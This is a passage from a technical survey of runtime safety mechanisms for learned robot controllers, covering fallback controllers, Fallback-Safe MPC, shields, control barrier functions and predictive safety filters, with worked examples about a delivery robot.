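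*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control of radio networks, expresses this requirement with nested sets. Every state in which the monitor raises no alarm must lie inside the recoverable set, which must lie inside the safe set. An alarm raised outside the recoverable set is "late by construction".

*Learning When to Act* (2026) applies the same idea to a backup that pushes harder the further a system tilts. Suppose the backup pushes with 2 newtons per degree of tilt and the motor can deliver at most 20 newtons. The motor can't supply the required force beyond 10 degrees, so the switch has to happen before the tilt passes that angle.

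A recoverable set calculated from a model may be too large for the real robot. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a robot designed for city pavements, which had to stay within 1 m of its path. Before each action, their system predicted where the robot would end up and switched to a backup controller if that state was not recoverable. In simulations that used the same equations as the analysis, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit. On the real robot, with deliberate steering faults, the one-step version let it stray 5 to 11 m. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead still allowed three violations, and only 0.75 seconds kept the robot within the limit in every setting.

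These switches depend on the robot's physical state, so engineers can place the threshold well inside the recoverable set. An uncertainty score isn't tied to distance or speed and can cross its threshold in any state, so a robot that relies on one has to remain recoverable throughout normal operation, for example by never driving faster than the gap ahead allows.

### What each fallback takes for granted

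| Fallback | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brake to a standstill | There is room to stop, and standing still is safe |
| Hold | Hover, or keep an arm still | The robot can sense and correct drift, and nothing is about to hit it |
| Retreat | Retrace the last few seconds of movement | The way back is still clear |
| Model-based controller | Plan a path to a safe place | The model and its sensor data are accurate enough |
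| Human | Call a remote operator | The operator responds in time, and the robot is safe while it waits |

Even stopping can be unsafe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) distinguishes a stop that cuts power immediately from a controlled stop that keeps power on while the machine comes to rest. Legged robots can fall when switched off, and some driverless cars have caused harm while pulling over.

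Other fallbacks depend on the surroundings. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a mug when its planned path becomes unsafe. It can set the mug down only if it can reach a suitable surface. They also warn that a sensing failure can affect the policy and the fallback at once. If snow covers the delivery robot's only camera, a backup planner that uses the same camera cannot detect obstacles either.

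Model-based fallbacks also depend on how other people behave. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* explains that planners can guarantee a path to safety only if other road users act as the model predicts. It adds that the logic for handing control between redundant systems can also fail, and that researchers working on safety algorithms tend to neglect this.

A remote operator who takes two seconds to respond is too slow to be the only fallback for a moving robot, but can help once it has stopped. So when no proposed action passes its safety check, the system in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) first tries to brake, then to reverse to the last state that had a safe action, then to search for a new plan, and finally asks a human to take over. The paper recommends reporting how often each fallback occurs alongside the collision rate, since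 a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

For a robot arm, there is rarely a formula like v²/(2a) that shows whether a fallback will work. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the state of a simulated arm throughout each run, then restarting it many times from the saved points. The paper called a point recoverable if the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of finishing the task from there, which measures task success, not safety.

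The VLA model OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs on one set of tasks. Only 14 of these runs contained a point from which the policy could recover by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery was also an option, in which the arm froze, put down anything it was holding and pulled back. In other conditions, the same script made success less likely.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

Much of the earlier work on uncertainty-triggered fallbacks assumed that the fallback would always be safe to use. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone of Stanford University, showed in 2023 how to drop that assumption. Their method uses a model predictive controller (MPC) and is for robots that use a neural network to estimate their own state from camera images.

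The design begins with where the fallback should end. Engineers choose a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely without the camera. This is smaller than the recoverable set, which also contains the states from which the robot can still reach safety. Formally, X_R is a recovery set under a recovery policy π_R if

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R

for every state x in X_R and every possible disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. Here g(x) is what the remaining sensors measure, and f gives the next state. The delivery robot could use the set of states in which it is standing still with its brakes on. A drone that has lost its camera may still know its tilt and speed but not its position, so it can't reliably hover inside a fixed area. Its recovery set might be "landed in a field with the motors off".

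The engineers then decide how large an error in the network's estimate the robot should tolerate. A wider tolerance makes the robot drive more cautiously, because its plans must work for every error in that range, but a narrower one makes it switch to the fallback more often.

At each step, the planner computes a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed time, using only the remaining sensors and allowing for every tolerated error and disturbance. Both plans must start with the same action, which the robot carries out. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot continues with the fallback plan it has already started, so it doesn't have to make a new one from a bad estimate.

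For example, suppose the delivery robot's estimate of the gap can be wrong by 0.3 m. The robot moves at 2 m/s and decides ten times a second. Holding its speed for one more step uses 0.2 m, and stopping afterwards takes 1 m, so it can hold its speed only if the estimated gap is at least 1.5 m. Below that, no fallback plan can start with "hold speed", so the planner has to slow the robot down even without an alarm.

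The last part is the trigger, which can use any score that tends to rise when the network's estimates become unreliable. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, using the score from each faulty run at the moment the network's error first exceeded the tolerance. Using only one score per run avoids treating successive images from the same run as independent.

Together, these parts give a guarantee for a whole run:

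P(no safety violation) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV

Here δ is the risk the engineers accept, and N is the number of calibration runs in which the network's error exceeded the tolerance. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the faults in real use differ from those in calibration. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With δ = 0.04, N = 99 and TV = 0, at least 95% of runs will be safe. If TV is 0.2, the guarantee falls to 75%.

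The guarantee also requires an accurate model of the robot's motion, known limits on disturbances, reliable remaining sensors and a workable fallback plan at the start. TV is probably the hardest to check, because nobody can measure how much future faults will differ from past ones. It is zero if the robot uses the same controller and meets the same range of conditions as in calibration. The guarantee can cover rain even if it was absent from the network's training data, but only if the calibration runs included it.

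Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone, with a perfect monitor in place of the calibrated trigger. In one test, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. Fallback-Safe MPC first kept a landing on the near side possible, slowed down, and crossed only when it found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A version that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed came down on the road.

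They tested the full method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its network had learned to estimate the aircraft's position from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In a demonstration without the fallback, it began to rain and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. The fallback was to brake, which required only a speed measurement. The researchers calibrated the trigger on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others, in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. With the total permitted risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left the runway.

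### Successors to Fallback-Safe MPC

Fallback-Safe MPC assumes that the robot can select a fallback as soon as an alarm sounds. Choosing between several fallbacks can take longer, particularly if a large language model makes the choice. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) addresses this delay with a method called AESOP. A fast detector flags anything unfamiliar, and a language model then determines whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the planner keeps several fallbacks possible, which usually slows the robot.

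In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model chose. Fallback-Safe MPC, which made no allowance for the model's delay, did so 23% of the time, and a planner that looked for a fallback only after the alarm did so 15% of the time. The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. In hardware tests, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average, long enough for a drone flying at the simulation's 2.5 m/s to travel almost 8 m. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues left open what the drone should do if the answer comes late.

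Reaching the chosen landing area is safe only if the choice was right. In a separate test with written descriptions of flight hazards, GPT-4 classified 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones as needing a fallback. Current models would probably do better, but AESOP's planner cannot correct a wrong choice.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal flight, large models look for landing places and list possible hazards, so after an alarm the system only has to plan a path that avoids those hazards. On a real drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing hazards took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. Planning the path after the alarm took 1.3 seconds.

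FORTRESS can recognise dangerous combinations of familiar things, such as a person on a ladder. However, it doesn't restrict normal flight to ensure that a safe path always exists. If there is no safe path to the first landing place, it tries others. A drone moving at 2 m/s would travel about 2.6 m while FORTRESS planned a path, so it is better suited to slow robots or open spaces.

Two papers keep the stricter requirement. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) applies the shared first action to groups of robots and requires their fallback plans to end in a safe resting state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews gatekeeper, which can be used with an existing policy. Gatekeeper calculates how long the policy could continue before switching to the backup would no longer be safe, and the backup takes over when that time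 reaches zero. If the delivery robot is 3 m from an obstacle and needs 1 m to stop, it can continue at 2 m/s for one second.

### Switching back

Once the danger has passed, the fallback controller can return control to the learned policy. If it does so too early, the policy may cause the same problem again, and control can alternate rapidly between the two. This can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, because each switch can cause a new disturbance before the last disturbance has died away.

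One solution is a dwell time, the minimum time a controller must keep control before the next switch. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for it:

τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ)

Here τ is the number of time steps, κ is the largest factor by which a deviation can grow after a switch, and ρ is the factor by which it then shrinks at each step. If a switch can triple the deviation and each step then reduces it by 10%, τ must exceed ln 3 / ln(1/0.9), or 10.4, so the controller must keep control for at least 11 steps. That is 1.1 seconds for a robot that decides ten times a second.

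A fixed dwell time has to cover the slowest recovery, so it is often longer than necessary. In the 2025 parcel-robot study, Jäger and colleagues used a dwell time to ensure the robot was stable before hand-back. Their 2026 system instead returns control as soon as the robot is close enough to its path and pointing in roughly the right direction. The threshold for hand-back can be stricter than the edge of the stable region, so small fluctuations don't cause repeated switches. When the 2026 system protected a neural network trained on human driving, the backup stepped in about once per run on a city test track, for around a second each time, and the robot strayed at most 0.41 m.

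That rule works because the robot's position caused the switch. If snow caused it, moving back to the centre of the pavement will not make the policy more reliable. An uncertainty-triggered fallback also needs evidence that the uncertainty has fallen, such as a score that has stayed below a second, lower threshold for some time. If the snow continues, the robot may need human help.

Fallback-Safe MPC never switches back because its statistical guarantee covers only the first fault in a run. AESOP returns control if its language model classifies the unfamiliar object as harmless. In one hardware test, a keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the drone then landed as planned.

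### Does taking over help?

Several recent systems let a recovery controller briefly take over from a struggling VLA model, then hand control back. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) uses a failure predictor to trigger the recovery controller. In *ReCoVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a recovery policy that raised average success from 10.0% to 53.3% when unfamiliar objects replaced the usual ones.

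Many VLA models choose their actions partly at random, so a run that a recovery system seems to have rescued might have succeeded on a second try without it. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang et al., 2026) reviewed five recovery systems, including ReCoVLA, none of which had been compared with a plain re-run of the same situation or with a simple scripted recovery that took over and handed back at the same times. ReCoVLA's gain is probably too large to be chance, but it is unclear how much of it required a learned recovery policy.

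Sheng and colleagues made both comparisons using π0.5, with its weights unchanged, on four simulated tasks from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. They tested 324 starting situations per task, three times each, which gave 3,888 pairs of runs with and without the recovery system. They also reran the unaided policy from the same starting situations as a placebo.

The recovery system took over when the arm stalled late in a run. It usually could not do so until the run had lasted 20% longer than the time within which three quarters of successful runs had finished. A small neural network then controlled the arm for 40 steps before handing back control. The network was trained on rescues by a planner with full access to the simulator, but its only input was the arm's joint angles.

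| Task | Success without help (b) | Failures rescued (ρ) | Failures that succeeded on re-run | Successes broken (β) | Successes that failed on re-run | Net change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a block | 54.0% | 63.5% | 43.2% | 29.1% | 36.8% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 25.2% | 27.9% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) |
| Place object to the left | 38.3% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 30.4% | 33.6% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) |
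| Place object to the right | 34.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 41.8% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) |

The system clearly helped with the hammer task and had no detectable effect on the other three. Even on the hammer task, a plain re-run would have achieved about two thirds of the apparent rescues.

The net change follows from an identity:

net = ρ(1 − b) − βb

Here b is the success rate without help, ρ is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and β is the share of successes that it turns into failures. For the hammer task,

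net = 0.635 × 0.460 − 0.291 × 0.540 = 0.292 − 0.157 = 0.135

In 1,000 runs, the system would turn about 292 failures into successes and 157 successes into failures, a net gain of 135 successes. A plain re-run would change about 199 outcomes in each direction, for no net gain.

The intervention breaks even when ρ/β equals b/(1 − b), where b is the policy's success rate without the intervention. For the hammer task, ρ/β is 2.18, above the break-even value of 1.17. If the policy already succeeded 90% of the time, the break-even value would be 9, so a recovery system that improves a weak policy can make a strong one worse.

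Sheng and colleagues then replaced parts of the system with simpler ones. In one version, the arm moved back to where it had been 120 steps earlier and then returned control to π0.5. This raised success on the hammer task by 14.9 points when a stall triggered it and by 15.3 points when a timer did. Neither result was detectably different from that of the learned version, but the data were too imprecise to show that they were equally good. Pausing the arm and making a fixed movement that ignored the situation each changed success by less than two points. This suggests that the improvement came from returning the arm to an earlier position rather than from interrupting the policy.

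Success also depended on how long the recovery controller kept control. In tests on three of the tasks with a closely related version of the network, extending its control from 40 steps to 80 lowered average success by 4.2 points. Shortening it to 20 steps made little difference on average but lowered success on the hammer task by 5.4 points. The scripted retreat was much less sensitive to duration.

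Screening out false alarms did not help much either. Ignoring an alarm avoids the risk of ruining a run that would have succeeded, but gives up the chance to rescue one that would have failed. If switching rescues a fraction ρ of failing runs and ruins a fraction β of successful ones, ignoring alarms is worthwhile only when more than ρ/(ρ + β) of the ignored alarms are false. For the hammer task that threshold was 68.6%, and the best classifier reached 63.3%.

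The study provides limited evidence about uncertainty-triggered fallbacks because its triggers were a stall and a timer rather than an uncertainty score, and it measured task success in simulation, not safety. When the task was to place an object to the left, the scripted retreat turned successful runs into failures more often than a re-run did, by 12.6 percentage points. Sheng and colleagues note that on a real robot, a retreat at the wrong moment could cause a collision.

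They also calculate that resetting the scene after each failure and trying again would raise success on the hammer task by about 19.9 points, more than any of the recovery methods. This would require a reliable way to detect failure and put the objects back.

Stopping early and resetting saves time when a run is going to fail but wastes it when the run would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms such a system can afford. In simplified form, their break-even rate is

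f* = p/(1 − p) × S/F

where p is the share of runs that fail, S is the average saving per failure and F is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose one run in ten fails, stopping early saves 0.3 of the cost of a reset, and a false alarm costs 1.1 resets. The system can then afford to interrupt only 3% of successful runs. In their experiments, even a perfect detector of failures could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%, far below the 10% false-alarm limit in the earlier calibration example. These costs cover only time and resets. If a failure could injure someone, S would be much larger and more false alarms would be acceptable.

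## Shields and safety filters

The fallback controllers described so far mostly take over when the policy seems unreliable. A shield instead tests whether each proposed action could move the robot out of the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid failure. If the shield relies on a particular fallback controller, the safe set is that controller's recoverable set.

### Why one check per step is enough

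*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) writes the test as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the shield can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. To verify an action, the shield uses a model of the robot to compute every possible next state, and it accepts the action only if all of those states are in the safe set. The model has to be conservative. If the delivery robot's brakes can deliver between 2 and 2.4 m/s², the shield assumes 2 m/s². It therefore rejects some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the model is right.

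If the robot starts in the safe set, the shield keeps it there indefinitely, even though it checks only one action at a time. Every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the robot in the set, and the shield allows only such actions. The next state is therefore also in the set, and the same reasoning applies to every later state.

Finding the safe set is the hard part. Engineers can compute it in advance, describe it with a formula, or have the robot search for a safe plan at every step.

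### A shield built from a written rule

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the set in advance. Their example is a 100-litre water tank whose controller opens and closes an inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out.

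1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In this language, G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) means that the level always stays below 100 litres.
2. They write a simplified model with a finite number of states, which lists the levels that could follow each valve setting.
3. Software combines the rule and the model into a game. The controller chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows. The water tank's game has 602 states.
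4. The software removes every state in which the opponent can force a violation, whatever the controller does. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so it repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states are the winning region.
5. When the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of the winning region.

The resulting shield won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. If the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve is closed for three seconds. The software computed these margins from the rule and the model, and they serve the same purpose as the delivery robot's stopping distance.

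Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Any unnecessary blocking therefore comes from the model being too coarse.

But a finer model quickly becomes too large. With 100 possible gaps and 30 possible speeds, the delivery robot's model would have 3,000 states. Adding one pedestrian with 10,000 possible positions and 100 possible velocities would raise that to 3 billion. Alshiekh and colleagues kept their models small. For a simulated car learning to drive around a block, the shield tracked only which sides of the car were close to a wall, and computing it took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

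### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a formula instead of a list of states. The function h is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the delivery robot, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

Here d is the gap to the obstacle, and v²/(2a) is the stopping distance, as before. The gap alone would not work as h, because its rate of change depends only on the current speed. The robot could reach the edge of the set while still moving, and braking could not stop it instantly.

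Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. It says that a system stays in a set if h is not decreasing whenever the system is at the edge. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere, which would stop the delivery robot from ever getting closer to an obstacle. The modern condition lets h decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

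ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h. The constant α sets how fast the robot may use up its margin. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.)

The gap shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/a

Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives the largest acceleration the robot may use:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

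Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², with α = 1 per second. The policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Gap | h | Largest permitted acceleration | Command sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

At 5 m, the policy's command passes through unchanged. At 3 m, the robot can at most hold its speed, and at 1.5 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s². The limit reaches full braking exactly at the edge of the set, so inside the set the required braking never exceeds the brakes' capacity.

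A robot that also steers has several permitted combinations of steering and acceleration, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Each obstacle adds one constraint.

If h never falls faster than αh, it can't fall below h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value and t is the time elapsed. This bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so h stays positive and the robot stays safe.

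Real controllers act in steps, so they need a version of the condition that compares h before and after each one:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin h that the robot may use up in one step. A smaller γ makes the robot slow down earlier and more gently. For a robot that decides ten times a second, γ = 0.1 gives almost the same result as α = 1, and at a gap of 1.5 m the robot has to brake at 1.48 m/s² or harder. With γ = 1, h only has to stay at or above zero, so the robot could accelerate at up to 2.7 m/s² for one step but would then have to brake fully.

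### Predictive safety filters

Finding a suitable h is much harder for a robot with many joints than for one driving in a straight line. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) removes the need for h by searching for a backup plan at every step.

The filter looks for a short plan, meaning a sequence of actions that keeps the robot within every limit and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. For the delivery robot, that set could be all states in which it is standing still. If such a plan can start with exactly the proposed action, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, the robot takes the first action of the plan that starts closest to the proposed action.

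Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from an obstacle, moving at 2 m/s, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second. That would leave the robot 1.30 m away at 2.1 m/s, and it would need 1.10 m to stop, so a backup plan exists and the filter accepts the action. If the policy then outputs the same action again, accepting it would leave the robot 1.08 m away but needing 1.21 m to stop, so the filter substitutes slight braking, at 0.16 m/s². That uses up the margin, so the robot has to brake fully from the next step on.

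When the search finds no new full-length plan, the robot can continue with the rest of its previous plan, which still leads to safety. Fallback-Safe MPC uses the same technique, but its backup plan must also work without the camera.

This reasoning requires an accurate model, but Wabersich and Zeilinger wanted to use models learned from data. Their filter therefore plans within limits that tighten with each step it plans ahead, which leaves room to correct for prediction errors. In their experiment, the limits were 2% tighter after one step and about 38% tighter after 20. The filter also avoids plans that enter regions where the model is too uncertain. Together, these measures keep the system safe at all times with a chosen probability, provided that the model's error bounds hold with that probability.

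The filter was tested in simulation on a controller learning to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without going past 185. The controller succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of practice, and never exceeded the limit. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method exceeded the limit.

While the robot is running, a predictive filter needs more computation than a barrier function. The pendulum filter planned 20 steps ahead each time, whereas the delivery robot's barrier function needs only one line of arithmetic.

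### Masking, replacing and projecting

When an action fails the test, Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three responses, which differ in how much choice they leave to the policy. In the barrier example, the delivery robot at a gap of 1.5 m must brake at 1.5 to 2 m/s².

- **Masking** offers the policy only the safe actions, so it chooses a braking rate between 1.5 and 2 m/s².
- **Replacement** lets the policy propose anything and substitutes a safe action if the proposal fails. The substitute might be full braking at 2 m/s² or a random choice from the safe range.
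- **Projection** also lets the policy propose anything, but substitutes the closest safe action, which is braking at 1.5 m/s².

Only projection produces a safety filter in the sense used here, because it makes the smallest change needed to keep the action safe. It requires a way to measure how close two actions are, which may not exist for choices like "wait" and "call the lift". Masking requires the whole set of safe actions, which can take too long to compute while the robot is moving. Replacement needs only one safe action, so it is often the simplest to build. Replacement and projection also work with an already trained policy.

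Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five reinforcement-learning algorithms. All three prevented every safety violation, and replacement gave the best average performance. Training also went better when the policy received a penalty each time the shield intervened. Penalties also helped in the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, described earlier.

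Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a policy trained with a penalty may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that a shield works has four premises, and each can fail on a real robot.

A shield protects only against the hazards its rules cover. One that only prevents collisions will let a delivery robot drive off a kerb. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. Their rules required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers. It never broke either rule, but neither rule covered the objects it had to avoid or destroy.

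Engineers sometimes narrow the safety rule on purpose. No controller can stop a cyclist from riding into a stationary robot, so many systems guarantee only "passive safety" or "legal safety", which exclude unavoidable collisions that others cause.

**The model covers what the robot can really do.** Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested what happens when this stops being true. They trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its shield used the same barrier as the delivery robot, written in terms of the vehicle's mass m and braking force F:

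h = d − mv²/(2F)

The shield was designed for a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, which gives the delivery robot's deceleration of 2 m/s². The researchers varied the force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, one at a time, without updating the shield. The vehicle collided mainly when its brakes were weak or it was heavy. With half the braking force, it needs twice the distance to stop, but the shield still uses the original stopping distance. Worn brakes or a heavy load of parcels could cause the same problem in a delivery robot.

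Giving the shield the correct values eliminated collisions at every setting tested. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often because the vehicle needed more room to stop. Retraining the policy usually made little further difference.

In this experiment, the simulator supplied the exact new mass and braking force. On a real robot, someone would have to notice and measure these changes. Weighing the parcels is easy, but detecting worn brakes may require regular braking tests.

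Engineers can also design the barrier with a margin for error. Ames and colleagues show that a barrier function can bring a system back after a small error pushes it out of the safe set, because the condition forces h to rise whenever it is negative. However, this only works if the robot can physically make the required correction. If the delivery robot is 0.9 m from an obstacle at 2 m/s, h is −0.1 and the condition requires braking at 2.1 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. If the engineers had designed the barrier for braking of only 1.5 m/s², the robot would have started slowing down earlier and kept some braking power in reserve.

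**The robot knows its state.** The proof assumes that the shield receives the correct state, or one with a known maximum error. A shield can allow for that error with a safety margin, as Fallback-Safe MPC does. If it subtracts 0.3 m from a measured gap of 1.5 m, h falls from 0.5 to 0.2 m, and at 2 m/s the delivery robot has to brake at 1.8 m/s² instead of 1.5. The margin does not help if the camera misses the obstacle.

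This problem can go unnoticed in simulation. The policy that played Seaquest received only the screen image, but its shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A shield for a VLA model usually can't read the state directly, so it has to rely on cameras and other sensors, which can fail in the same conditions as the policy.

Inside a correctly computed safe set, a safe action always exists, but engineers often build the set one hazard at a time, which can leave states with no safe action. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a delivery robot while a cyclist follows close behind it. Braking would avoid the pedestrian and driving on would avoid the cyclist, but no action would avoid both.

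A filter based on optimisation has no solution when no available action satisfies all its constraints, so engineers have to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor model errors can leave a predictive filter without a solution. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it permits violations of the limits while steering the system back towards states where the original filter works. This gives the robot a sensible action to take, but it can't undo a violation that has already happened.

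### Robots that get stuck

The most common practical complaint about shields is that they make robots too cautious or stop them from finishing tasks. This can happen because a shield guarantees only that the robot never violates its safety rules, and a robot can satisfy most such rules by never moving.

Suppose a van is parked across the delivery robot's usual route. The policy learned the route when it was clear, so it keeps proposing to drive forward. The shield replaces each proposal with a stop, and the robot waits until the van leaves. A shield that changes each proposed action as little as possible can have a similar problem, because it lets the robot drive up to the edge of the safe set, where it may get stuck or oscillate.

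*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) makes the shield look further ahead. Dyna-Q keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, along with a model of what each action does. The shield checks whether the policy's next few actions would all be safe. If not, it copies the relevant part of the table and updates the copy by simulating actions from nearby states, correcting any that are unsafe. The updated copy shows which safe action is most likely to lead to the goal, and the shield still checks that action before the robot takes it.

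They tested the method on two small grids that differed from the training grids. In one, new obstacles blocked the usual route. In the other, a gate that had always been open stayed closed until the third time step. The table shows the number of steps each method took, divided by the fewest possible.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that stops the robot | Never arrived | 1.000 |
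| Predictive shield, no extra steps ahead | Never arrived | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, one step ahead | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, two steps ahead | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Policy retrained on the new grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |

Looking one step ahead was enough to get the robot around the obstacles. At the gate, stopping worked best because the gate soon opened. If it had stayed closed longer, the stopping shield would have kept the robot waiting, while the predictive shield could have found another route.

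Better paths took more computing time. With new obstacles, each step took 1.15 seconds with one-step lookahead and 1.76 seconds with two-step lookahead. Even the simple stopping shield took 0.75 seconds per step at the gate, so the relative times are more informative than the absolute ones.

The method is less suited to moving obstacles. An obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that has to avoid all 25 leaves the robot little room to move. A delivery robot on a crowded pavement would have the same difficulty. Predicting more precisely where people will go would give it more room, but a narrower prediction is more likely to be wrong, which would violate the assumption that the model covers everything that can happen.

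### Learning the safe set from data

The methods so far require a model or at least bounds on its error. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the safe set from recorded movements. It looks for a set of states in which the robot can stay for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, starting from any state in the set.

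The method resembles the water-tank game, with probabilities in place of an opponent. It starts with the set of all non-failure states. For each state and action, it estimates the probability of remaining in the set and subtracts a margin, which is larger where there is less data. It then removes every state where even the best action's reduced estimate is below 1 − ε, and repeats both steps until no more states are removed.

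The estimate could still be too optimistic, because some states may remain in the set only through luck in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect fresh data to check the finished set before the shield uses it. The guarantee also requires a known list of features that describes the robot's behaviour well enough and a small safe set for the robot to start from.

One test of the shield used a modified version of MountainCar, a simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The test covered two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 training runs each. For each algorithm, all 30 runs stayed safe throughout training with the shield, compared with only 9 of 30 without it.

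The effect on task performance is less clear. DQN reached the goal in 28 runs, up from 23, while SARSA reached it in 20, down from 23. These differences are small enough to be chance, although a cautious shield could plausibly stop the car from building up the speed it needs. Hashimoto and colleagues also tuned the safety margin for the experiment, so the perfect safety record does not directly test the theoretical guarantee.

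A small risk per step can add up. If a shield guarantees a 99% chance of staying in the safe set at each step, the guarantee over 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the delivery robot takes 100 steps in ten seconds. The real risk may be much lower than the guarantee allows, but a robot that runs all day needs a very small ε for the guarantee to be useful.

The method is also hard to scale. The car's state has only two dimensions, position and speed, and the researchers covered it with a grid of 6,000 points. A robot arm that works from camera images may have a state with more than a hundred dimensions, too many to cover with a grid.

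### TAIL-Safe: a learned score in place of a proof

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) protects a robot arm without a proof of safety. It trains a network to estimate how safe each proposed action is, then corrects the action if the score is negative. The system works like a shield, except that the network estimates the boundary of the safe set.

The score combines three measurements: whether the target object is in view, whether the scene looks like the training data, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp. A small network changes their weights during the task, since the gripper inevitably blocks the camera's view just before it closes. This gives a score h for the current moment. A second network estimates Q, the lowest value that h will reach during the rest of the run:

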